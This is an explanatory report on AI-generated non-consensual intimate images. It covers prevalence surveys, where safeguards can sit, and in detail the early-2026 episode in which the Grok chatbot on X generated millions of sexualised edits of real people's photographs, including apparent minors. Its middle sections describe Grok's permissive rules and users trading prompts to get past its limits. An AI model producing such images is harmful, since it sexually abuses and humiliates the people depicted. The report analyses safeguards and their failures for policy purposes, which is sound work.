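# Can safeguards in AI models curb synthetic non-consensual intimate images?

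## What synthetic intimate images are and how they reach their victims

Synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery (synthetic NCII) is imagery made or altered with AI that shows a real, identifiable person nude, nearly nude or in a sexual act without their consent. Newspapers often call it "deepfake pornography". *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, a Brown University study by Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), notes that activists object to the phrase because "pornography" implies consent. The source can be any ordinary photograph, such as a yearbook portrait or a social media post.

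Consent separates synthetic NCII from consensual AI pornography, in which the figure is invented or a real performer has agreed to the use of their likeness. Software can estimate whether an image contains nudity, and sometimes whether a face belongs to a famous person, but it cannot determine from the image whether the person consented. A developer who wants to stop the abuse therefore has to block some legitimate material too, or trust users to tell the truth about consent.

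Researchers group synthetic NCII with leaked and secretly filmed images as image-based sexual abuse. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) defines this abuse as creating, taking or sharing intimate images without consent, including threats to share them. Unlike a leak, which requires an existing intimate image, synthetic NCII can depict people who have never taken one.

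When the person depicted is under 18, the image is also child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and consent is irrelevant. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) takes this position on all sexualised images of children generated or manipulated with AI. American federal law also covers pornographic AI images of minors that depict no real child, which fall outside the definition of synthetic NCII.

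### From face swaps to a single photograph

In December 2017, Reddit users made dozens of fake nude images of female celebrities with a face-swap model, which places one person's face on another's body. Their forum had more than 90,000 subscribers. Reddit banned it in February 2018, and many members moved to a dedicated website that grew into the largest community of its kind. This was an early case of displacement, in which blocked users or content move to another tool or site.

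Face swapping used to require many pictures of the target, specialist software and some skill, typically, according to *There is nothing fake about the harm* (Flynn, Eaton and colleagues, 2026). DeepNude, a 2019 app, removed most of that work by automatically "undressing" a photograph, and it reached more than 95,000 active users. It failed on photographs of men because its training pictures showed only women.

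From 2022 onward, a different technique, the diffusion model, let the public make realistic pictures of almost anything. Nudify tools are websites, apps or bots that turn a photograph of a clothed person into a sexual image or video. Today they need one photograph and a few minutes. General-purpose chatbots can do similar things if they have no safeguards to prevent it. Around the turn of 2026, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, produced thousands of sexualised images of women and girls.

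### How a diffusion model makes and edits pictures

A diffusion model starts out as a neural network that removes noise. During training, software takes a captioned picture x₀ and mixes in random noise ε to get a spoiled version xₜ:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The number ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1, for a clean picture, to nearly 0, for pure static. The network takes in the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and estimates the noise, ε. Training adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error in that estimate. After training on enough pictures, the network can start from static and repeatedly subtract a little of the noise it predicts. Tens of these steps produce a picture that fits the caption.

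Editing adds an existing photograph to this process. The software can start from a copy of the photograph with noise added, regenerate one region and leave the rest unchanged, or take the photograph together with a written instruction. In every case, the new pixels are made up. A nudified photograph contains no information about the victim's actual body, because the network fills in whatever its training images make likely. This dependence on training images explains why DeepNude failed with men, and why developers hope that removing sexual images from the training data will weaken a model's ability to produce them.

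Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of pictures. It can add a subject or a kind of content that the original model handled badly, including content the developer deliberately left out. Adjusting every weight takes a lot of memory, so hobbyists mostly use a method that needs less, called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA keeps each original table of weights, W, unchanged and learns two thin tables, B and A, whose product is a correction, so the model computes with W + BA. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. For a correction of rank 16 (the width of the thin tables), B and A together hold about 131,000, less than one percent as many. They fit in a small file that people can post online and anyone with the same base model can load. Some of these files let a model generate the likeness of one particular person.

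### Where a safeguard can sit

A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can see each request, refuse it, close the user's account, or quickly tighten the rules for everyone. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot see how the copies are used or recall them. Running such a model no longer requires a data centre. UNICEF USA describes abusers running open-source image generators on consumer-grade hardware.

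Many nudify websites don't fit neatly into either category. They are technically hosts, since they run a model on servers and receive every photograph users submit, but their operators have no wish to refuse requests. Which models they run is mostly unknown because, as Ding and colleagues observe, the sites advertise "AI" without naming the system they use.

Whether a model-level safeguard remains in a downloaded copy depends on where the developer put it. Filtering the training data and concept erasure, which alters a trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen kind of content, both change the weights, so their effects remain in the copy. However, fine-tuning can undo both, and neither is completely effective to begin with. Ding and colleagues cite research in which models could generate CSAM even after their developers had filtered the training data. Refusal training, which makes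 a model decline certain requests, works mainly in chatbots that process a request before passing it to an image generator. A diffusion model on its own can't refuse a request and returns an image whatever the prompt.

Filters on requests and outputs are part of the service built around a model. One program screens the text and the uploaded photograph, and another checks the finished picture before the user sees it. These filters can be strict, and a provider can repair them within hours of a failure, but they cover only the copy of the model running in that service, so someone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

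### How many people are victims or perpetrators

Estimates of how many adults have been victims vary widely, so the wording of the survey question matters. In mid-2023, Umbach and colleagues surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries through the polling firm YouGov. They found that 8.0% said that since turning 18 someone had created, without permission, an image in which "their face and/or body were digitally altered" to show them nude or in a sexual way. The question covers any digital alteration, including manual editing in Photoshop. A companion paper on what appears to be the same survey, *Attitudes Towards and Knowledge of Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery in 10 Countries* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024), covers deepfakes in particular. In that paper, 2.2% of respondents were victims, or 1.2% counting creation alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert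 review written for governments, also uses the 2.2% figure. Respondents who had seen an altered picture of themselves may not have known how it was made, or may not have called it a deepfake. Flynn and colleagues put the range across adult studies at 1.8% to 14.1%.

In the newest large survey of perpetrators, from 2026, Umbach and a different group of co-authors surveyed 7,231 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026), a summary on the news site PsyPost, reports that 3.2% admitted to creating, sharing or threatening to share AI-made sexual images of someone without consent. One question asked how often respondents had "posted, sent, or shown a fake or digitally altered nude/sexual image" of another adult without permission. The rate was 6.1% in Britain, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the United States.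 The three national samples were about equal in size, so the pooled figure is presumably weighted by population, which would explain why it is so close to the American rate. A further 18% of respondents had deliberately viewed sexual deepfakes. The true rates may well be higher, because people have reasons to hide this conduct.

In November 2025 Thorn, an American nonprofit that works against child sexual exploitation, surveyed 1,003 children from an opt-in panel and put its deepfake questions to the 657 who were aged 13 to 17. Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) reports that 4% answered yes to "has anyone ever used technology to create deepfake nudes of you?" Two percent said they had made such an image of someone else, and 7% had seen one of another young person, with a further 13% unsure whether they had. Four percent of 657 is about 26 teenagers, so small changes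 from year to year mean little. Thorn's earlier *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) found 6% among 1,200 people aged 13 to 20, but the difference is not evidence of a decline.

UNICEF's estimate is based on stronger sampling. With the child-protection network ECPAT and the police organisation INTERPOL, it ran nationally representative household surveys in 11 countries, with about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each. Scaling the answers up to those countries' child populations, UNICEF estimates that at least 1.2 million children had their images manipulated into sexual deepfakes within a single year. In the worst-affected countries, the rate was 1 in 25. UNICEF's statement does not include the survey question, so its estimate can be compared only roughly with Thorn's lifetime figure.

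One study's results differ greatly from those of other studies. Steel (2026), in *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*, reports that 36.3% of 557 American teenagers had been the subject of a non-consensual AI nude, and that 55.3% had made at least one nudified image, most often of themselves. Steel calls the sample nationally representative, but it was a quota sample from a commercial panel, and only 967 of the 9,098 parents who saw the consent form agreed. Of the 936 young people who then started the questionnaire, 264 gave an age outside 13 to 17. Neither victimisation nor use varied significantly with age or with whether a parent was in the room. This is odd for behaviour of this kind, and careless answers would also produce it. The results should carry little weight until someone repeats the study with a probability sample.

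High numbers for exposure are easier to believe. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) is based on a nationally representative survey of 1,314 American teenagers from autumn 2025. Fowler's *New research finds teens are making sexual deepfakes of people they know* reports that 44% of them had seen fake nudes or other sexualised AI imagery, and that nearly one in five had made some or knew someone who had. The 44% includes sexual AI pictures of any kind, whereas Thorn's 7% counts only deepfake nudes of other children and teenagers. The better surveys suggest that a few percent of teenagers know of a synthetic intimate image of themselves. Surveys of victims cannot measure how many people are depicted without ever finding out.

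In two surveys, men and boys were more likely than women and girls to report an altered sexual image, although Flynn and colleagues cite estimates that women make up about 99% of the people in pornographic deepfake videos online. The figures were 9.4% of men and 6.6% of women in the ten-country survey, and 5% of boys and 2% of girls in Thorn's sample. The discrepancy is probably partly because the video counts cover public websites, where actresses and singers dominate, while surveys pick up what circulates among acquaintances, including crude edits meant as a joke. One Australian man in the ten-country survey described his experience of image abuse as army friends having a laugh. Men and women who report similar rates of abuse can still experience it very differently. Among people who had suffered any form of image-based abuse, women were 1.69 times as likely as men to report damage to their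 mental health, and twice as likely to report that the same perpetrator abused them in other ways.

### How the images travel, and what they do

The public websites are also a poor guide to how a typical victim encounters the image. In *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, an interview study with both victims and perpetrators, images were most often sent by direct message to the victim, to the victim's friends and family, or to the perpetrator's own friends in private chat groups. The sender is usually someone the victim knows. Current or former sexual partners were the most common targets in the three-country survey of perpetrators, and nearly two-thirds of the teenagers who had made AI sexual images, or knew someone who had, said the pictures showed people they knew personally. A social network can search its public pages for abusive images, but it is much less able to search an encrypted chat between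 classmates, where removal depends on somebody reporting the picture.

In the ten-country survey, 30.9% of people who had suffered any kind of image-based abuse had told nobody. For every response the survey listed, more of the people who tried it called it unhelpful than helpful. In Britain, under-18s can report sexual images of themselves through a dedicated service called Report Remove. *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* describes how the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the charity that assesses these reports, gets illegal images taken down and can try to block further sharing in advance. This blocking relies on hash matching, in which a platform compares a short fingerprint of each uploaded image with a list of fingerprints of known abusive images, so it works only for images that someone has already found.

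In the most detailed study of the harms, Flynn and colleagues interviewed 15 Australian victims and 10 perpetrators in June 2024. Much of what the victims described matches older research on leaked images: anxiety, depression, shame, social withdrawal, and fear that the picture will surface again before a job interview. For some, the threat to make or share an image was enough to keep the anxiety going. Because the images were fabricated, victims also had to prove to relatives, employers and possibly the police that a convincing picture was false, and they did not know how. One woman told her manager that a subscription page with sexual images of her was fake, and he replied that he had thought it was a side hustle. Perpetrators spoke of banter and experimentation and stressed how easy the tools were to use, which one said had surprised him. Twenty-five interviews can show what kinds of harm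 occur, but not how often.

A clear "AI-generated" label would help the woman with the sceptical manager, but labelling intimate content does not necessarily prevent the harm, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of the government review. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) reports that women in Bangladesh, where norms about female reputation are strict, faced blame and social sanctions even when people knew the content was fake. Many preferred silence to a legal process they saw as inaccessible or risky. It is uncertain how far this applies in more permissive societies, but an image can humiliate someone even when nobody believes it is real.

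Harm arguably begins before an image is shared. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (2024) follows the legal scholars Chesney and Citron in treating the creation of such an image as an invasion of sexual privacy, because it exploits one person's sexual identity for another's gratification. However, several victims of image-based abuse in the ten-country study reported no harm because their pictures had never circulated. Their answers carry some weight in measuring suffering but less in deciding what is permissible, and an unshared image can still be used as a threat. Platforms cannot remove a picture that stays on its maker's phone, so only controls on creation can address these cases.

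In an experiment by Eaton et al. (2025), participants from Australia, Britain and the United States judged these images less harmful to male victims than to female ones, and less harmful to Black women than to white or Asian women. A system that relies on a moderator or police officer to take a complaint seriously may reproduce that bias.

### Eleven technologies and one measure

A point of control is a place in the chain from model to victim where someone can block or remove images or punish those responsible. Ding and colleagues provide the most complete list of candidates, with eleven technologies in five roles. They reviewed more than a hundred sources, including academic papers, journalism, court filings and platform rules, and kept only technologies for which several concrete sources documented a role.

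| Role | Technologies | Who could act there |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets; generative AI models; generative AI interfaces | Dataset curators, model developers, operators of apps, websites and chatbots |
| Distribution | Distribution channels | Social networks, messaging services, dedicated websites |
| Discovery | Deepfake creation communities; search engines; advertisement platforms; app stores | Forum hosts, search companies, advertising networks, Apple and Google |
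| Infrastructure | Developer platforms; critical service providers | Sites that host code and models; cloud, domain-name and sign-in companies |
| Monetization | Payment processors | Card networks, payment firms, cryptocurrency services |

Separating models from interfaces is useful because one model can sit behind a chatbot, a website and a phone app, and a restriction on the chatbot leaves the other two open. Search engines and service providers matter too. One perpetrator in the Australian interviews found his tool through an ordinary web search. The dedicated site that took in users forced off Reddit survived years of public criticism but closed in May 2025, with over 650,000 users, after an unnamed service provider cut it off. Legislators have mostly targeted the individuals who make or spread the images. Only 5 of the 63 American state laws that Ding and colleagues read explicitly target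 technology companies or developers.

What the map lacks is quantities. It shows that search engines and payment firms both play a part, but not how much of the abuse depends on either, and its makers name the relationships between the technologies as work still to do. To compare one control with another, some common measure is necessary, and a simple product will serve:

reduction = s × e × (1 − d)

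Here s is the share of production that passes through the point of control, e is the share of attempts there that the control blocks, and d is displacement, the share of blocked attempts that succeed elsewhere.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one hosted service makes 30% of all synthetic NCII, that a new filter stops 80% of the attempts on it, and that half of the people it stops get their image from another tool. The filter would reduce the total by 0.30 × 0.80 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.12, or 12%. A filter that stopped every attempt would raise the reduction only to 15%. With the original filter, the reduction would be almost 22% if only a tenth of the people it stopped got their image elsewhere.

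The formula's reductions for different controls cannot be added together, because a single image may involve an open-weight model, a nudify website, an advertisement and a card payment, and blocking any one of them could have stopped it. For measures that act after an image exists, such as removal by a platform, the formula has to be applied to circulating copies instead of images produced. It also counts every image equally, whether its maker deleted it within the hour or sent it to the victim's employer. The term s is usually the hardest to estimate, because the surveys record whether an image exists but seldom which tool produced it. Evidence on market share therefore has to come from web traffic, app downloads and the places where makers of these images discuss their methods.

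## Grok on X: what happened when a hosted model did not refuse

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own account on the social network X and replies publicly to anyone who writes to it. Around New Year 2026, users had it make enormous numbers of sexualised pictures from other people's photographs. So much of this output was public that researchers could count it. Because Grok is a hosted model, xAI could have refused every one of the requests. The company has since merged into SpaceX, Musk's rocket firm, and is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence. X belongs to the same group.

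### Sixteen days without a block

On 29 December 2025, X introduced one-click editing of images with Grok. Citing a lawsuit by the state of Virginia, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that users could have Grok alter a picture already on X and then share the result there. On 31 December, Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and use rose sharply. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, counted more than 4.4 million images posted by Grok's account between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

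X's head of product announced on 6 January that a four-day surge in traffic had brought the highest engagement in the network's history. He did not mention the images. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that Musk mocked people who raised concerns and made light of the problem for almost two weeks.

X first restricted Grok's image generation on 8 or 9 January, when it limited the feature to paying users (accounts differ by a day, probably because of time zones). The number of images fell considerably, but any subscriber could still generate them. Virginia argues in its lawsuit that the change "simply made that generation profitable" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*).

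X did not restrict the content itself until 14 January, when it announced that it would no longer let anyone prompt Grok's account for images of real people in bikinis or other revealing clothing. Later that month, Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women into leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The rule also covered only Grok's account on X. Grok's standalone app and website continued to produce sexual content in private, and on 22 January Google and Apple were still offering the app, although their policies prohibit apps that do this.

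### What the estimates count

The most widely quoted figure, three million sexualised images, comes from the CCDH. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted over eleven days from 29 December, and used an AI tool to sort them. The results, which The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces, were 12,995 sexualised images, of which 101 appeared to show children. Scaling up gives the published totals:

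12,995 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

101 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300

Sampling error matters little for the first total, which it could shift by about 30,000 either way. It matters more for the second, which is based on a count of only 101. A reasonable range for that total is 19,000 to 28,000.

Classification errors are a bigger concern, and they also affect the two totals differently. If the AI tool wrongly flagged 5% of innocent pictures and missed 5% of sexualised ones, the true sexualised share would be about 67% instead of 65%, a small difference. But images of children made up only 0.5% of the sample. If the tool wrongly put one picture in 400 into that category, those errors would account for half of the 101 images counted, unless somebody checked each one by hand.

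Conger and colleagues reached a lower number by a different method. They ran two AI models over 525,000 images that Grok posted between 1 and 7 January, one to find pictures of women and another to pick out the sexual ones, and then reviewed a selection by eye. They estimated that at least 41% of the images were sexualised images of women, which would be at least 1.8 million out of 4.4 million. The CCDH's total is higher partly because it includes men and children and covers two more days. Musk sued the CCDH in 2023 over its earlier research on X. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. Readers who distrust the CCDH because of that history can rely on the newspaper's figure instead.

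Neither figure is a count of synthetic NCII. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the CCDH's definition included anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, as well as people in sexual positions, so an ordinary beach picture would qualify, as would Musk's picture of himself. The CCDH also did not look at the prompts, so its total mixes edits of real photographs with images of people Grok invented from a text description. No classifier could determine whether the person in the picture had agreed. Some of the three million images were certainly harmless, but the sample also contained many people in transparent clothing or almost no clothing, including named singers, actresses and politicians.

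Nobody has published a breakdown that would settle how many of the images were abusive. Even if only one in ten of the newspaper's estimated 1.8 million showed a real woman nearly nude or in a sexual pose against her will, that would be 180,000 images in nine days. The largest dedicated website for sexual deepfakes held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Videos take more work and are usually more explicit, so this comparison is a guide to volume, not harm.

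The estimate for children has been distorted the most in retelling. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 CSAM images. This presents a central estimate as a minimum and a broad research category as a legal one. Still, even the lower end of the range would be an extraordinary number for a mainstream product. Removal was slow, and on 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still accessible on X. Some images stayed available at their direct web addresses after the posts had gone.

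All these totals leave out whatever people made in the app and on the website, where no outsider could count.

### Where a hosted service can stop a request

A provider can intervene at five points, the first being the language model that reads the user's message. In refusal training, this model learns from many examples of forbidden requests, each paired with a refusal. The provider can add rules in a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before every conversation, which staff can rewrite in minutes. If the model declines a request, it never calls the image generator. But its decision depends on wording, so it may accept a rephrased version of a request it would 	refuse if put bluntly.

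Many services run a classifier, a separate and smaller model, alongside the chatbot. It scores how likely each request is to ask for sexual content, and the service blocks any request that scores above a threshold. With a low threshold, the service catches more abuse but also refuses more innocent requests, such as a shop's request to edit its swimwear catalogue.

The uploaded photograph is more informative than the words of the prompt. Software can detect a realistic face, estimate whether the person might be a minor, and check the file by hash matching. Since it cannot detect consent, the workable rule is to prohibit any edit that undresses or sexualises anyone in an uploaded photograph.

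The generator then produces an image, and an output classifier examines it before anyone sees it. This check does not depend on how the user phrased the request. The classifier can also compare the image with the original. If a person is clothed in the original but nude in the output, that is strong evidence that the generator removed their clothing.

Account penalties, which include warnings, limits on volume, suspension and reports to the police, determine how many times a person can try. Suppose the other checks together miss 5% of abusive requests and each attempt is independent. Someone with 20 attempts then has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Suspension after the third refusal cuts that to 14%. In practice people learn from each refusal, so the risk from unlimited attempts is higher than this calculation shows.

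Unlike most image services, X also had a record of which account had posted a photograph and which account was asking for the edit. A rule that only the original poster could have Grok edit a photograph would have prevented strangers from doing so in the replies, without any need to judge nudity. It would not have prevented an abuser from uploading the photograph again and editing that copy. The D.C. Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit* describes a similar demand by a coalition of American attorneys general that X let users control whether Grok can edit their content.

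### What Grok lacked

These checks are useless if the rules behind them permit the image, and Grok's rules were permissive by design. According to Virginia's complaint, which quotes xAI's published system prompt materials, xAI told Grok to "assume good intent", stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily imply someone underage, and placed few restrictions on sexual content. The company had marketed Grok from the start as willing to answer "spicy questions" that other systems reject. Both states allege that executives allowed sexual deepfakes to win market share, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026).

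Grok did have some limits. Virginia's complaint refers to them, alleging that users openly traded prompts for getting past them and that the companies were slow to respond. Much of what the researchers describe from the public account involves scanty or transparent clothing, which may mean that a check on full nudity was working and users settled for what it let through. Until 14 January, X had no effective rule against putting a real, identifiable person into revealing clothes, whether applied to the request, the photograph or the output.

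That evening Musk explained the intended policy in a post. With the adult setting on, Grok should allow upper-body nudity of "imaginary adult humans (not real ones)", varying with local law. This rule is harder to enforce than a ban on nudity because the software must determine whether a face belongs to a living person. When the user uploads no photograph, it can at best recognise a celebrity.

Account penalties have the least public evidence of any safeguard layer. The company says it takes action against accounts and notifies law enforcement when users try to break its safeguards. Michigan Public (2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that the stepfather of one plaintiff, a Wyoming woman in her twenties, used Grok to generate about 7,000 sexually explicit images. If the number is right, that volume should have drawn attention to his account. The suit also alleges that the company failed in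 its legal duty to adequately report suspected child exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports.

Grok may have had very few staff to notice the misuse. Its safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents first reported by the Washington Post and cited by Vergnolle. By an outside estimate, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of that year.

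The company's defence is that "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool and that it tightened protections promptly. This is a fair description of the people who worked to defeat the limits, and every hosted model has some users like that. But it fits the first two weeks badly, because a plain request in a public reply was enough to get the edit. The company also took sixteen days to forbid the edit, although it can change its system prompt in minutes.

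### Why public replies made it worse

Someone who makes an image on a nudify website still has to decide to send it to someone. Grok removed that step by posting its answer in the thread beneath the victim's own photograph, where her followers would see it. Ding and colleagues stress that the images went directly into X's comment section, and they describe Grok as a tool for creation that had also become a channel for distribution.

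People could become targets within a day or two of posting a photograph. A class-action plaintiff, called Ohio Doe in court papers, posted a photograph on 1 January and says Grok publicly posted at least six altered versions over the next two days. KQED reports her account and that of a New Jersey man who posted a shirtless photograph on 4 January and found two altered images the next day. Both people reported the images to X.

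People could also learn the method from public replies, since anyone reading a thread saw what another user had typed and the picture it produced, and could add their own request. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), from the research group Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), found that requests often came as threads of increasingly vulgar demands under pictures that women had posted. It identifies public humiliation as a common motive for making such images. A private tool serves that motive less well, because an image made there reaches the victim's followers only if its maker posts it. Moving the generator out of public view therefore has some value even if it does not stop production.

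### What the block achieved

ISD also provides the best record of demand after the restrictions. It searched X for posts asking Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance, and found over 428,000 between November 2025 and 1 April 2026. Most dated from the end of December to 11 January. There were over 33,000 in February, or about 1,200 a day, and over 15,000 in March, or about 500 a day.

ISD's keyword search evidently missed a great deal. Conger and colleagues' estimate of 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days is more than four times ISD's count of requests over five months. Some requests may have produced several images, and some posts had probably disappeared by the time ISD looked, but keyword searches also miss unusual phrasing. ISD's counts are therefore better evidence of a trend than of a total, and they are good evidence of a trend only if the search missed a roughly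 constant share of requests.

Most of the requests came before the 14 January block, so the dates do not support crediting it with the decline. The payment requirement of 8 or 9 January is a more likely cause, and Conger and colleagues say that it significantly reduced the number of images. But the wave also coincided with the peak of media attention. In ISD's monitoring, news coverage of synthetic NCII rose from 3,307 posts in December to 18,510 in January. People learn from news stories that a tool exists, and a craze driven by attention will fade when attention does, with or without a safeguard. A new fee, a new refusal and a loss of interest would all reduce requests, so the request counts are not enough to tell these causes apart.

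Grok's output is a better test of the safeguard than the number of people asking, because the safeguard has worked on any request that Grok ignores. Conger and colleagues saw Grok ignore most requests for bikinis after the block. By late March, ISD judged that Grok "appears to have stopped producing the requested content". In January, the North Carolina Department of Justice, on behalf of the attorneys general who were pressing xAI, said that the measures appeared to have reduced the number of sexualised images. All three assessments are impressions, without a count of requests made and images returned. But they agree, and they concern the account whose output is easiest to check, so the block probably worked well there, at least for the obvious cases.

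That makes the 15,000 requests in March harder to explain. Some users may not have heard about the change, and others may still have succeeded occasionally. Many may not have cared whether they got a picture. Publicly asking Grok to undress a woman, under her own photograph, is itself harassment, and an image filter does not block the text of the request.

How much the block reduced abuse overall depends on how much abuse moved elsewhere. In January the nearest alternative was Grok's own app and website, which worked just as well for blocked users. They could also use nudify websites or open-weight models. No published study followed these users, so the amount of abuse that moved is unknown.

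The gap in the standalone service may never have closed completely. According to Virginia's complaint, state investigators got inconsistent results when they tested Grok shortly before filing in November 2026. In late March, ISD could also still find sexualised pictures on X that Grok had made in December.

### How other hosted models behaved

Virginia argues that most major AI developers had designed their products so that they could not produce sexualised images, in order to avoid non-consensual ones. If so, xAI fell short of a standard that its competitors had shown to be practical, and it cannot use the usual excuse that the problem is technically too hard.

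However, competitors' safeguards have also failed. Ding and colleagues cite a WIRED investigation which found that people had used OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to "strip women in photos down to bikinis", although both companies run hosted models with several layers of checks. These failures involved swimwear, the category that dominated the early requests to Grok, probably because a filter for nudity will pass a bikini. To stop the edit, a service has to check whether the person was wearing more in the original photograph, and some such edits are legitimate, for example in holiday pictures and fashion shoots.

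A news story about a model producing a non-consensual intimate image doesn't show how often the model complies, which could be once in a thousand attempts or nine times in ten. Grok stood out in January because it complied often enough to produce millions of images in public. Nothing comparable has come to light for ChatGPT or Gemini. The difference between the companies is real, but its size is uncertain because ChatGPT and Gemini answer each user in private, which leaves outsiders much less to count.

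Smaller services appear to do worse than the large chatbots. When ISD looked for ways to create these images in early 2026, it found articles and forum posts recommending general-purpose image editors, video generators and clothes-changing tools, alongside websites built to undress people in photos. The general tools were not made mainly for sexual imagery, but they seemed to lack safeguards against it. Their operators control the servers, as OpenAI and Google do, so they could add safeguards.

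A regulator could measure refusal rates properly by sending identical requests, with photographs of consenting testers, from new accounts on each service. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, planned a similar test of X. Digital Policy Alert lists a "behavioural audit" of X and of Grok on X in February and March 2026, in which Ofcom's researchers would use accounts and devices under its control. Ofcom's latest public update, from October, does not include a refusal rate.

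### Where the investigations stand

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January, two days before the block on undressing edits. It called the block a "welcome development", according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*, but kept the investigation open.

British law limited what the investigation could cover. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that the Online Safety Act covers content that users share with one another, search results, and services that publish pornography. The Act generally does not cover an image that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet, unless the image is pornographic, in which case the service must keep children from seeing it. On X, the same image could count as illegal content that the platform had to prevent and remove. But Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of the image in Grok's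 standalone app, even though the January restrictions did not apply there. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection authority, opened a separate investigation of X and xAI, also on 3 February. Its remit is wider in this respect because it can examine whether Grok's development and use processed personal data lawfully.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that accounts without a verified adult age had been able to access some age-gated pornography on X, and that X fixed the fault at once. The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. In October, after the fix, Ofcom set aside the child-protection duties, without making findings, to concentrate on illegal content. As of its 14 October update, Ofcom had not issued the provisional notice that must come before any penalty. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying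 worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which obliges very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Fines can reach 6% of global annual revenue. Vergnolle examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a potential risk. One rated the spread of CSAM a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or a system related to it, so the company had no right to leave it out. Her reading seems sound for the version that replies in public threads, because it posts from an account on X, but less obviously so for the standalone app. The Commission had not announced a decision by 3 December 2026, the week an EU ban on nudification tools took effect.

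Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok in January without waiting for an investigation, the fastest sanctions anywhere. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* reports that Japan began a probe and Canada widened one it had started in February 2025. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a Le Monde article that Vergnolle cites.

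In the United States, the pressure has come through the courts. Victims filed the class action in California on 23 January. The venue is in dispute because X's terms have directed users to sue in northern Texas since November 2024. One plaintiff, who is apparently not an X user, alleges that her father had Grok alter pictures of her as a minor and that those images never appeared on X, so her claim concerns only the generator.

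State and city governments have mostly relied on consumer protection law, which they use to challenge the company's own promises rather than its users' conduct. The City of Baltimore (2026) filed first, on 24 March. According to Insurance Journal (2026), its complaint alleges that xAI promoted Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant for everyday people while the tool generated non-consensual sexual images. Virginia and Oregon followed on 23 November. Virginia alleges, among other things, that X's statements in January about its new restrictions were false or misleading, given what the app and website still allowed. Oregon goes further and argues that releasing the tool without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice.

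The penalties could reach $2,500 for each wilful violation in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon. The total would depend on what a court counts as one violation, and Oregon wants every misleading statement or omission counted separately. Both cases were unresolved at the start of December 2026. Both states also want injunctions, which may matter more than the money to the people in the photographs, because an injunction could require the company to keep particular safeguards in place. Depending on its wording, it could also leave the choice of safeguards to the company's engineers.

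## A 2026 study of 4chan: which models make the images

Grok is only one hosted model. How much refusals by all hosted models could reduce synthetic NCII depends on the share of it that those models produce, which surveys of victims seldom reveal. The best evidence comes from 4chan, an anonymous and lightly moderated message board. For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), all of the German information security research centre CISPA, collected images from the board and used software to estimate which model had produced each one.

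### What the researchers collected

The study examined one of 4chan's adult boards, where users typically post a photograph of a clothed person and ask others to make a sexual picture or video from it. For *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had read 1,000 randomly chosen opening posts from the same board, dated between November 2024 and September 2025. They found that 86.1% asked for synthetic NCII.

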